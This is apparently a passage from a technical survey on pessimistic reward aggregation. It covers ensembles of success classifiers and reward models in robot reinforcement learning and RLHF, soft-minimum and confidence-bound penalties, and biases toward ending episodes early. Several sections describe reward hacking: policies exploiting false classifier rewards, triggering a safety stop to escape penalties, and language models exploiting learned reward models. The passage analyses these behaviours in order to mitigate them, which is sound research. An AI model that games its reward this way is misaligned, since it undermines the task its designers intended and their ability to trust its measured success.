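Here $r$ is the uncertain reward, and for an ensemble the expectation is the average over the members' scores. For the novel failure, the soft minimum is 0.58 at $\lambda=1$, 0.35 at $\lambda=5$, 0.25 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.13 at $\lambda=50$. It approaches the mean score, 0.65, as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the minimum score, 0.10, as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. For the familiar success, the soft minimum stays above 0.97 at all four settings.

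Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this formula from a worst case over nearby beliefs. Let $P$ be the current belief about the reward, which for an ensemble puts probability $1/K$ on each member's score. An imaginary adversary replaces $P$ with another belief $Q$ to make the expected reward low, but pays for moving away from $P$:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

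The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log(Q/P)]$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and is zero when they are equal. A larger $\lambda$ makes movement cheaper. The adversary's best choice is

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{P(r)\,e^{-\lambda r}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\lambda r}]}$$

which moves probability towards low rewards. From this formula, $\log(Q^*/P)=-\lambda r-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\lambda r}]$. Averaging over $Q^*$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the price, $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\lambda r}]$. When this is added to the expected reward, the two $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$ terms cancel and the soft minimum is left.

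For the novel failure at $\lambda=5$, the adversary raises the weight on the member that scored 0.10 from 20% to 71%, and on the member that scored 0.30 from 20% to 26%. The other three share the remaining 3%. This lowers the expected reward from 0.65 to 0.18, and adding the penalty of 0.17 for changing the weights gives the 0.35 in the table. The adversary can barely lower the reward for the familiar success, because all its scores are high.

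If the belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation has a simple form. Its integrand is the normal density times $e^{-\lambda r}$, and completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\lambda r-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}=-\frac{\big(r-(\mu-\lambda\sigma^2)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\lambda\mu+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The first term on the right belongs to a normal density with its centre at $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$, which integrates to 1. So $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda r}]=e^{-\lambda\mu+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$, and therefore

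$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

If the uncertainty is normal, the adversary shifts the whole distribution down by $\lambda\sigma^2$. The penalty for this shift is half its size, so the net reduction in reward is $\lambda\sigma^2/2$. This is exactly the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with a coefficient of $\lambda/2$.

Five success scores between 0 and 1 are often far from normally distributed. At $\lambda=1$ the normal formula gives 0.58 for the novel failure, the same as the exact formula. At $\lambda=10$ it gives −0.05, which is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues note that no belief over the members' scores could justify such a value. They still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because the exact one depends on finer features of the distribution that are hard to estimate from a few members. For success scores the exact formula seems better,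 because it takes as little compute and always stays within the range of the members' scores.

They derive the rule but don't test it in training, and the derivation doesn't determine how cautious the reward should be. They set $\lambda$ from the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. This leaves the designer one less choice to make, but they acknowledge that the two quantities serve different purposes and need not be equal. A robot trained from scratch usually has no such penalty from which to set $\lambda$.

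Pessimism is also an assumption. The same paper shows that averaging over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian model of control gives $+\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$, which is *higher* than the mean when the members disagree. The adversary turns disagreement into a penalty. The argument for including one is that training pushes the policy toward states whose reward is overestimated.

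### Why larger ensembles need new settings

Adding members to a unanimous vote makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common. If each member independently misses a fraction $q$ of true successes, $K$ members miss

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

At $q=0.05$, five members miss 22.6% of successes, ten miss 40.1% and twenty miss 64.2%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that members err independently. A five-member vote would miss only 5% of successes if all the members missed the same ones, and 25% if no two members ever missed the same one. Real five-member ensembles probably miss well below 22.6% on familiar images, because members trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also weaken the ensemble's protection against false positives.

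If all five votes are required and the members are independent, each member can miss only about 1% of successes to keep the overall miss rate at 5%. Each member then needs a lower threshold, which makes it accept more failures too. Requiring only four of the five votes, with the original threshold, reduces the overall miss rate from 22.6% to 2.3%.

The minimum of a continuous score drifts in a similar way, since a larger group is more likely to include an unusually low score. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation for the expected minimum of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution:

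$$\mathbb{E}[\min]\approx\mu-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The minimum then acts like a confidence bound whose coefficient depends on the size of the ensemble. It is about 0.6 for two members, 1.2 for five, 1.6 for ten and 2.3 for fifty. A threshold that suits the minimum of five would be too strict for the minimum of fifty. The product also falls with size, and much faster: ten members that all give 0.9 have a product of 0.35.

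Confidence bounds change less as the ensemble grows, because more members give a better estimate of the same standard deviation. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared penalties computed from ensembles that predict how a simulated robot moves. As the ensembles grew, penalties that take a maximum over members changed most, while the standard deviation and variance changed least.

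The right penalty coefficient can change with the size of the ensemble. With five members, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues, so two equally unfamiliar images can receive very different penalties by chance. Larger ensembles reduce that noise, so a coefficient that compensated for it may no longer be suitable. Lu and colleagues also warn that the coefficient has to change with the type of penalty or the number of models.

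It makes sense to fix the number of members and the rule first, and then choose the threshold or coefficient by checking the combined score on held-out successes and failures. The held-out successes should include some from new angles, since a cautious rule is most likely to reject those. If all of them were familiar, almost any rule would seem to reject few real successes.

### Probabilities, log-probabilities and logits

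A classifier's raw output before the sigmoid is its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probability, log-probability and logit always rise and fall together, so the minimum picks the same ensemble member on all three scales. So does any other rule that picks a member by rank, such as taking the second-lowest score.

Rank-based rules need the members to share a scale. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that members may not share one if they are reward models trained on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. Each member can end up with a different constant, so the lowest score may just come from the member with the lowest constant. They fix this by training each member to give the two answers in a comparison scores that add up to about zero. Success classifiers don't need this correction because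 they learn from labels on single images.

Means and confidence bounds depend on whether they are computed from probabilities, log-probabilities or logits. For the novel failure, averaging probabilities gives 0.65, averaging log-probabilities gives 0.48, and averaging logits gives 0.79, with the last two converted back to probabilities. Averaging logits is less cautious here than averaging probabilities, and an extremely confident member has a large influence on the result. If the member that gave 0.99 gave 0.9999 instead, the mean of the probabilities would rise by 0.002, while the mean of the logits would correspond to a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.79.

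At $c=1$, the bound is 0.28 when computed on probabilities, 0.24 on logits and 0.19 on log-probabilities. At $c=2$, the bound on probabilities is −0.10, which can serve as a reward but isn't a probability and has no real logarithm. Clipping the bound to a small positive number makes the logarithm defined, but it also gives the same reward to every state whose bound falls below that number. A bound computed on logits always converts back to a number between 0 and 1.

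*HEDGE* (2026), a detector for AI-generated images, combines five models on the logit scale to preserve disagreement that probabilities can hide. This can cause problems for a confidence bound. For the earlier image with raw outputs of 6, 9, 14, 20 and 30, the bound on logits at $c=2$ is −1.3, or a probability of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would get no reward, although every member gives a success probability above 0.99. Withholding the reward might be sensible far from the training data. But the members could also differ in how large their outputs get on ordinary successes, and the bound would then reject those too.

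The scale of the final reward is a separate choice. For a reward model trained on yes-or-no labels, Wang and colleagues show that the log-probability is the right reward if the aim is to make outcomes more likely in proportion to their probability of being good. With this reward, raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an outcome about 1.01 times as likely. With the logit as the reward, the same change makes it about ten times as likely, though a classifier probably can't tell the two cases apart reliably. A policy rewarded with logits keeps gaining by pushing the classifier towards more extreme outputs, which encourages it to exploit the classifier.

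### Negative rewards and early endings

*SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, uses $\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$ as its classifier reward, as Singh and colleagues did. This reward is never positive, which matters if an episode can end early, because many programs implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the end. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) describe the consequence for robots that learn by imitating an expert, with a reward of the same logarithmic form. Every extra step lowers the total reward, so an agent can do better by ending the episode quickly than by doing the task.

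Pessimism lowers the reward for each unfamiliar step, which can make ending the episode early better than completing the task. Suppose the robot has to pass through 20 states with the novel failure's scores before it can seat the module, which ends the episode. Each step earns $\log 0.65\approx-0.43$ with the mean and $\log 0.10\approx-2.3$ with the minimum, for totals of about −9 and −46 without discounting. Now suppose the robot can also end the episode at once by pressing hard enough to trigger a safety stop, with a penalty of 20. It does better to carry on under the mean but to trigger the stop under the minimum, even though the scores are the same in both cases.

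Positive rewards have the opposite effect. Kostrikov and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move back and forth between two states before reaching the goal. If both moves along the expert's path earn a positive reward, the agent may collect more by going back to repeat the first than by finishing. A robot that earns the success probability at every step may likewise hover near the slot if seating the module ends the episode. Pessimism can help because it lowers the reward for hovering in unfamiliar states. But a confidence bound that falls below zero reverses the incentive, and the robot may linger in familiar states and try to end the episode in unfamiliar ones.

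A test on a single task can miss a bias towards ending episodes early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose this bias. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, so a good result on the −1 version alone doesn't show that it has learned the task.

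Kostrikov and colleagues fix the bias by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of assuming that this reward is zero. For a success classifier, a simple alternative is to run every rollout for the same number of steps. Another is to treat the robot as staying in its last state forever. With a discount of 0.99, a last state worth −2.3 per step then adds about −228, so the robot gains nothing by stopping early in a failed state. Kostrikov and colleagues found a closed-form correction of this kind much less stable than learning the value step by step.

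A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't by itself encourage a policy to end episodes early, because it doesn't penalize failed steps. But it gives no credit for partial progress, so a policy whose early successes all look unfamiliar to the classifiers might never receive a reward of 1.

### When the success signal ends the episode

In the online training described in *Robometer*, the reward model's predictions also determine when an episode ends. It stops when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, or after 240 steps otherwise. The basic reward is −1 at every step and 0 at success, so a false success at step 60 gives a return of about −60 instead of −240. The learner also never records what would have happened if the robot had kept trying from that state. In two-stage tasks, a success signal in the first stage moves the robot on to the second, so a false positive there makes it practise the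 second stage with the first unfinished.

Luo and colleagues checked this stopping rule on the drawer task. The signal fired on 89% of the rollouts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and on 73% of the true successes. When they trained three policies with the Robometer recipe, which also rewards estimated progress, wrong-drawer failures rose about 9 percentage points more than they did under a reward based on the simulator's record of completion. Requiring several ensemble members to agree before stopping would help only if some of them could distinguish the drawers.

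The classifier checks for success at every step, so even rare false positives add up. If it wrongly signals success on 1% of failed frames, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in 240 steps is 91%. Missed successes are less serious under the same assumption, because the classifier can still detect the success on the next frame. A classifier that misses half of all successes would miss ten successful frames in a row about once in a thousand times.

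*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested the effects of false positives and false negatives in a system where a vision-language model gives a robot one command after another and a success detector decides when to move on. The researchers corrupted the detector's answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. Performance didn't suffer at 10%. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance severely, probably because the system moved on with commands unfinished, while false negatives hurt it moderately. But the researchers caution that they drew the errors independently for each state. A real detector that misses a success is likely to miss it in the following frames too, so the command may run on for a very long time.

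Pessimistic ensembles are likely to have this problem, since their false negatives come from views unlike their members' training data, and the view changes little from one frame to the next. A robot that has seated the module may keep moving and even pull it out again. If each step carries a penalty of 1, the robot is also penalised for every step on which the ensemble fails to recognise success. One remedy is to use the cautious score only for the reward and end every episode at a fixed time. This uses some robot time after each success but prevents the classifier's output from determining which data the learner receives.

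### Lowering the reward or the value

Pessimism can also enter at a later point in the calculation. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function $Q(s,a)$, a network that estimates the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An and colleagues train $N$ such networks on stored data and take the lowest of their estimates when they compute the training target:

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s',a')$$

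where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ the policy's action there and $\gamma$ the discount. The reward $r$ stays as it is. The networks disagree about actions that are rare in the stored data, and the minimum keeps the policy from choosing an action merely because one network has overestimated it. An and colleagues note that algorithms that collect new data often *add* the standard deviation instead, to encourage the robot to try actions with uncertain results.

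Taking the minimum over several value networks does little against a false success. Suppose a single classifier gives a reward of 1 for the module lying across the slot, and the robot has reached that state hundreds of times. The value networks have all learned from the same false reward, so even the lowest of their estimates is high. An ensemble of classifiers can still disagree about that image, however often the robot has visited the state, as long as nobody has labelled similar images. But the ensemble can't detect that the value function has overestimated an action the robot has never tried, so a robot may need both kinds of pessimism.

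Some penalties subtracted from the reward target errors in the predicted motion rather than errors in the reward itself. *MOPO* (2020) trains an ensemble to predict the robot's next state, trains the policy on these predictions and subtracts a measure of their uncertainty from the reward. One version uses the largest distance between any member's prediction and the ensemble's average. The penalty discourages the policy from entering states where the predicted motion is unreliable. A module lying still across the slot is easy to predict, so the penalty there would be small and the policy could still collect a false reward.

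Taking the minimum across classifiers before adding up the steps can give a different reward from taking it afterward. Suppose two classifiers score a two-step rollout, and the first gives 1 and then 0 while the second gives 0 and then 1. Each classifier's total is 1, so the lowest total is also 1. Taking the minimum at each step and then adding gives 0, because a different classifier gives the lowest score each time. The per-step method is always at least as cautious, and the gap can grow with the length of the rollout. The two methods agree when each classifier gives only one score per rollout, based on the final image or the whole video.

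## Experiments with pessimistic rewards, online and on stored data

No published experiment, in simulation or on a real robot, seems to test pessimistic aggregation directly. Such a test would train the same robot policy on one success classifier, on the mean of several, and on their minimum or lower confidence bound, then count how often each policy actually completes the task. The closest experiment multiplies the scores of two very different classifiers. Others use predicted rewards in a grid world or in industrial control, and the best-known comparison uses language models.

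### Two classifiers for one drawer

The closest experiment is Luo and colleagues' drawer task, in which a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained policies on Robometer's success probability, on a small task-specific success classifier that they call a verifier, and on the product of the two. All the policies started from one that succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 16.6%. The table gives the average changes after training, in percentage points.

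| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The verifier did just as well without Robometer, so this result gives little support for pessimism, even though a product is a cautious way to combine scores. The verifier probably did well alone because its training set included the failures that Robometer rewards. Luo and colleagues fitted it to 384 labelled rollouts, and 288 of those came from policies trained during development, some of them against the learned reward.

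The same paper offers a way to predict how other rules would have done. It considers training that maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective makes each rollout $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\alpha}$$

When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if and only if its average reward is higher than that of the rollouts it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other rollout. Luo and colleagues checked the rule about average rewards in nine sets of training runs. It correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine, and they made seven of these predictions before training.

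For the starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.70 and all rollouts an average of 0.34. The verifier's averages were 0.05 and 0.12, respectively. If the reward were the mean of the two scores, wrong-drawer failures would average 0.375 and all rollouts 0.23, so training should still make these failures more common. If it were the minimum, wrong-drawer failures would average at most 0.05, because the minimum can't exceed the verifier's score. That would remove nearly all of the reward for opening the wrong drawer, though the average minimum for all rollouts can't be calculated from these averages alone. Comparing aggregation rules for a real ensemble this way would take only 120 to 512 rollouts of the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

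Under stronger training, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Of the study's 20,992 rollouts, the 256 that Robometer scored highest included 156 wrong-drawer failures. The top 256 included 10 such failures when ranked by the product of the Robometer and verifier scores, but only 2 when ranked by the verifier score alone, so multiplying by Robometer's score slightly increased their number.

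Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment that restricted the policy to choosing among 24 fixed noise patterns, which a frozen network turned into movements. In two training runs on Robometer alone, successes fell from 12 and 10 out of 64 to 4 in each run, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 and 14 to 54 and 53. The product reward gave 56 and 52 successes, the verifier alone gave 55 and 53, and there were no wrong-drawer failures with either reward.

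Luo and colleagues used an ensemble of three small networks as the verifier for their second task, stacking a red cube on a wooden block. With the verifier's score as the only reward, four restricted training runs ended with 63, 57, 50 and 55 successes out of 64. Multiplying that score by the output of LIV, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, gave 63, 57, 52 and 52. LIV alone gave 6, 3, 2 and 5. The verifier-only runs probably come closest to training a robot policy on an ensemble of success classifiers. But the researchers chose the three-network design from nine candidates for the accuracy of its probabilities on 96 labelled rollouts, not to penalise disagreement. The results also don't separate the effect of having three networks from the effect of their 2,536 labels.

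### A confidence bound for an insertion classifier

*Bootstrapping Self-Supervised Learning of Binary Classification Using Error Bounds* (2026) tests a confidence bound on a robotic insertion task, but measures only the classifier's decisions, not what a policy would learn from them. The method treats a prediction as certain only when a lower confidence bound exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the method more cautious, as does reducing the significance level $\alpha$, which lowers the bound.

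With the Wilson score bound, the loosest setting ($\alpha=0.5$, threshold 80%) produced on average 36.1 false positives among 1,317 certain predictions. The strictest ($\alpha=0.05$, threshold 95%) produced 6.5 among 397. False positives fell by 82%, but certain predictions also fell by 70%, so the share that were wrong fell only from 2.7% to 1.6%. At one intermediate setting ($\alpha=0.05$, threshold 90%), the share was 3.5%, higher than at the loosest. Most of the reduction in false positives came from making fewer certain predictions. A robot rewarded only for certain successes would lose many true rewards, and the rewards it still received would be only modestly more reliable.

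The choice of bound also mattered. With a binomial interval instead of the Wilson score, the method made about 1,325 certain predictions and around 40 false positives at every setting. If this is the usual normal approximation, the reason is easy to see. For $n$ similar examples with a success rate of $\hat p$, the approximation puts the lower bound at

$$\hat p-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

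where $z$ grows with the confidence required. When all the examples are successes, $\hat p=1$ and the square root is zero, so the bound is 1 however few examples there are. The Wilson bound in that case is $n/(n+z^2)$, which for ten successes out of ten at $z=1.96$ is 0.72. An ensemble's lower confidence bound behaves like the normal approximation: when five members agree, their standard deviation is zero and the bound equals the mean, even if the agreement rests on very little data.

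### Averaging five reward networks

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested an ensemble of learned rewards in a much simpler environment, called "stay inside". It is a closed grid of 20 by 20 cells, and a wall with a two-cell gap divides it into an inside half and an outside half. The true reward ranges from −1 to 10 and favours staying inside. The reward networks learned from 2,500 comparisons between short fragments of behaviour, not from success labels. A program made these comparisons using the true reward.

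An agent called the sampler produced those fragments while training on the latest version of the learned reward. The researchers then froze the reward and solved for a new policy from scratch, called the relearner. A sampler can do well even with a flawed reward, since new comparisons may correct the reward wherever the sampler goes. A relearner gets no such corrections, so it better tests whether the reward can be exploited.

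They repeated this with 20 random seeds. When the reward came from a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When it came from five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well in both cases.

McKinney and colleagues trained each of the five networks on a bootstrap resample, normalised the outputs, and averaged them. The improvement is therefore not evidence for pessimism, and they attribute it to lower variance. The samplers mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the rewards outside, and a single network gave some outside cells falsely high rewards. Averaging five networks partly cancels their errors, which lowers the highest false reward.

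A rough calculation compares averaging the networks' rewards with taking their minimum. Suppose each of 200 outside cells gets an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of these errors is about 2.7 on average with one network, 1.2 with the mean of five and 0.5 with the minimum of five. If the best inside cell is worth 2 more than the outside cells, some outside cell will almost always look better with a single network, but almost never with the mean of five. If the inside cell is worth only 1 more, some outside cell will look better about 92% of the time with the mean and about 2% with the minimum. Averaging may have been enough in this environment simply because the true rewards inside were high.

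It is reasonable to assume independent errors here because these networks take each cell as a separate input, so the reward for an unvisited cell depends largely on random starting weights. Success classifiers trained on the same camera images make many of the same mistakes, so both the mean and the minimum would help a robot less than calculated.

In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, McKinney and colleagues found that training the samplers for longer between rounds of comparisons improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. They suspect that the comparisons came to cover mostly good behaviour, with too little information about how poor behaviour becomes good. The experiment used a single network as its reward model, so it is unclear whether an ensemble would have helped. The same problem could affect a success classifier whose labels come mainly from a policy that already does well.

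Other researchers had averaged learned rewards for similar reasons. To prevent overfitting, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) trained five networks on different random pairs of ranked demonstrations and rewarded simulated robots with the networks' average output.

### Minimum against mean inside a learned model

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did compare the minimum with the mean. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on stored data without collecting any more. Their method first trains four networks on the stored data to predict the next state and the reward, and then trains the policy on simulated rollouts through those networks. At each step, it takes the lowest of the four predicted rewards and the next state predicted by the same network. The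 policy maximises

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\Big[\eta\,\min_i r_i(s_t,a_t)-(1-\eta)\,\lVert a_t-b(s_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $b(s)$ imitates the policy that produced the data, and $\eta$ sets how far the new policy may depart from it. At $\eta=0$ the policy only imitates. At $\eta=1$ it maximises predicted reward with no restriction, which leaves it free to exploit errors in the predictions. The network receives $\eta$ as an input, so a user can change it after training.

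The researchers tested the method on 16 datasets of 100,000 steps each from the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with the delayed effects and hidden variables typical of industrial machinery. The data came from a bad, mediocre or optimised controller mixed with different amounts of random exploration. On most datasets, as $\eta$ increased, the true return rose to a single peak and then fell.

When they used the mean of the predicted rewards instead, the curves looked similar, except that the fall near $\eta=1$ was steeper on the data from the mediocre and optimised controllers. With one network instead of four, performance fell earlier and further. Swazinna and colleagues conclude that the mean is much easier to exploit than the minimum. This expected result is the most direct evidence for using the minimum over predicted rewards in a control task.

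However, the comparison changed how the next state was chosen as well as how the reward was calculated. The next state came from the network that predicted the lowest reward when the minimum was used, and from a randomly chosen network when the mean was used. Some of the difference may therefore come from pessimism about the next state rather than about the reward. The rewards also depend on sensor readings, and the networks err mainly by predicting the future badly, whereas a success classifier errs by misjudging an image of the present.

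Taking the minimum also didn't make unrestricted training safe. Swazinna and colleagues simulated a user who starts at $\eta=0$ and raises it in small steps until performance drops. On one dataset from the bad controller, the user reached 1.0. The user stopped at 0.2 on a dataset from the mediocre controller and at 0.35 on one from the optimised controller. When the data already contained good behaviour, staying close to it mattered more than lowering uncertain rewards.

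*MOPO* subtracts a penalty for uncertain predictions. Separate policies trained with it at a range of penalty weights often behaved very differently, even when their weights were close. An engineer with only stored data can't test which weight is right, because that would take trials on the real machine.

*Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) finds a similar sensitivity in planning, where a fixed learned model is used to choose actions. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between predictions gave small gains at selected weights on three simulated tasks, Reacher, PushT and Cube. Stronger penalties reduced success on PushT and on the navigation task TwoRoom. This penalty addresses uncertainty about motion, so the result is less closely related to success classifiers than the experiment with predicted rewards, but both suggest that the amount of pessimism has to fit the task.

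### Evidence from language models

Coste and colleagues directly compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty, but in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones on its labels, so they could check whether an answer with a high learned reward was really better.

The researchers tested the ensembles in best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. With the minimum or the variance penalty, choosing from more answers practically stopped making the true quality worse, and performance rose by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced exploitation and did better than a single reward model, but preventing exploitation altogether also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.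 The conclusions were the same with clean labels and with 25% label noise.

The reinforcement learning result is more relevant to robots, because best-of-$n$ sampling can only choose among answers the original model would produce, while a policy under training can move much further from the reward models' training data. A penalty can keep a language model close to its sensible starting behaviour, but a robot that starts from random movements has no such behaviour to stay close to. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced exploitation in language models but did not eliminate it, and that more remained when the members shared their pretraining.

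A reward can be made pessimistic without an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar answers in best-of-$n$ sampling with random network distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the output of another whose weights are fixed. The trained network's error is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as a measure of novelty. The paper standardises the reward and this error, then combines them. Penalty weights of about 0.6 to 0.8 reduced exploitation of the reward while preserving the benefit of choosing from more answers.

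The method worked only when the fixed network used features from the reward model, and without them it generally did no better than the reward model alone. For a robot, this suggests measuring novelty in the success classifier's features, since raw images can be unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a change of lighting. But the features may not distinguish some failures from successes, and those failures would not look novel.

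*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards in simulated tasks when value functions or simulated annotators disagree. It assumes that they disagree more when the reward error is larger, and all these penalties need a similar assumption.

### Labelling stored data

Robotics laboratories often have far more stored rollouts than success labels. An offline algorithm needs a reward for every step it trains on, so an engineer must discard the unlabelled rollouts or assign rewards to them. A learned classifier can supply these rewards, and a pessimistic estimate can lower them where the classifier has too little data.

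Pessimism does less harm with stored data than in online training, because the policy doesn't determine what data the learner gets. During online training, a robot that receives no reward for its first success may never seat the memory module that way again. In a stored dataset, the successful rollout is still available, and an engineer who suspects that the labels are too strict can reduce the penalty and retrain without using the robot.

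A policy trained only on stored steps also can't produce new images that fool the classifier, but a policy trained inside a learned model can exploit that model's predictions. False positives among the stored images still matter, especially when successes are rare.

*VLAW* (2026) reduces such errors by applying a threshold to a single model's output. Its reward model, a fine-tuned vision-language model, classifies a robot rollout as a success or failure from 16 frames. Direct yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so the method labels a rollout as a success only when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. But the threshold uses only the score, so it would still accept an unfamiliar failure that the model scores at 0.99.

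### Zero reward for everything unlabelled

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler method, which gives every unlabelled step a reward of zero and trains no reward model. When success earns 1 and everything else earns 0, this mislabels only the successes. If 2,500 out of 100,000 unlabelled images show successes, the rule labels 97.5% of the images correctly and produces no false positives.

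The unlabelled rollouts are still useful because they show what actions do. For example, an unlabelled rollout might show how to carry the module from the table to the slot, and a labelled one might show how to press it in. The value function can pass the reward for the labelled success back to the slot and from there to the table, even though no labelled rollout covers the whole task.

The cost is a bias against successes that are common in the unlabelled data. If a state and action appear $n_L$ times with the true reward $r$ and $n_U$ times with a reward of zero, a learner that averages over them effectively trains on

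$$\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U}\,r$$

The bias is harmless if this fraction is the same for all successes, because scaling every reward equally doesn't change the best policy. But if the robot can approach the slot from two sides, the fractions may differ. For example, successes from the first side might have 20 labelled and 20 unlabelled examples, and successes from the second might have 20 and 180. Their effective rewards would be 0.5 and 0.1. If the robot receives the reward only once, on success, and the discount is 0.99 per step, the policy would take up to 160 extra steps to succeed from the first side, although both kinds of success are equally good.

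Yu and colleagues analysed this trade-off between wrong rewards and the benefit of more data. They found the zero rule effective in simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation, and reduced its bias further by weighting some of the unlabelled data more heavily. The rule is a strong baseline for a pessimistic ensemble, which isn't worth training if it does no better than zero labels on the same data.

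Labelling unlabelled data with zero reward is pessimistic only if zero is the lowest possible reward. If the reward is $\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$, or −1 for every unfinished step, zero is the highest possible reward, and this labelling would make the policy seek out unlabelled states. With −1 per unfinished step, the pessimistic label is −1.

### The worst reward in a confidence set

In *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose a compromise between trusting a learned reward and ignoring it. Their algorithm, Provable Data Sharing, learns a reward from the labelled data, lowers it where those data leave it uncertain, and uses the result to label the remaining data. An offline algorithm then trains on all the data. They prove their guarantees for linear problems, in which the reward is a weighted sum of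 known features, $r(s)=\mathbf w^\top\phi(s)$. In the paper, the features also depend on the action, which is left out here because a success reward needs only the state.

The labelled examples give an estimate $\hat{\mathbf w}$ and a matrix that records which features they cover:

$$\Lambda=\nu I+\sum_n\phi(s_n)\phi(s_n)^\top$$

Here $\nu$ is a small positive number and $I$ the identity matrix. The confidence set contains all weights that are compatible with the labels up to a chosen radius $\rho$:

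$$C=\big\{\mathbf w:\;(\mathbf w-\hat{\mathbf w})^\top\Lambda(\mathbf w-\hat{\mathbf w})\le\rho^2\big\}$$

As in a Bayesian last layer, each labelled example reduces the uncertainty along the direction of its own features. To find the lowest reward that the set allows for one state, write the change in reward as

$$(\mathbf w-\hat{\mathbf w})^\top\phi(s)=\big(\Lambda^{1/2}(\mathbf w-\hat{\mathbf w})\big)^\top\big(\Lambda^{-1/2}\phi(s)\big)$$

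The first vector on the right has a length of at most $\rho$, and the product is lowest when the two vectors point in opposite directions. If no reward can be below zero, the cautious label is therefore

$$\underline r(s)=\max\Big(0,\;\hat{\mathbf w}^\top\phi(s)-\rho\sqrt{\phi(s)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s)}\Big)$$

This is a lower confidence bound in which the square root, the width, replaces the ensemble's standard deviation. Because the width is positive for every state with a non-zero feature, the penalty eventually exceeds every estimate as $\rho$ grows, and all unlabelled states get a reward of zero. Yu and colleagues' rule is therefore the limit of this bound as the confidence set becomes very wide.

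The table shows this for three invented images of the memory module.

| Stored image | Estimate | Width | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=3$ | $\rho=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar view | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Success, new camera angle | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, module across the slot | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

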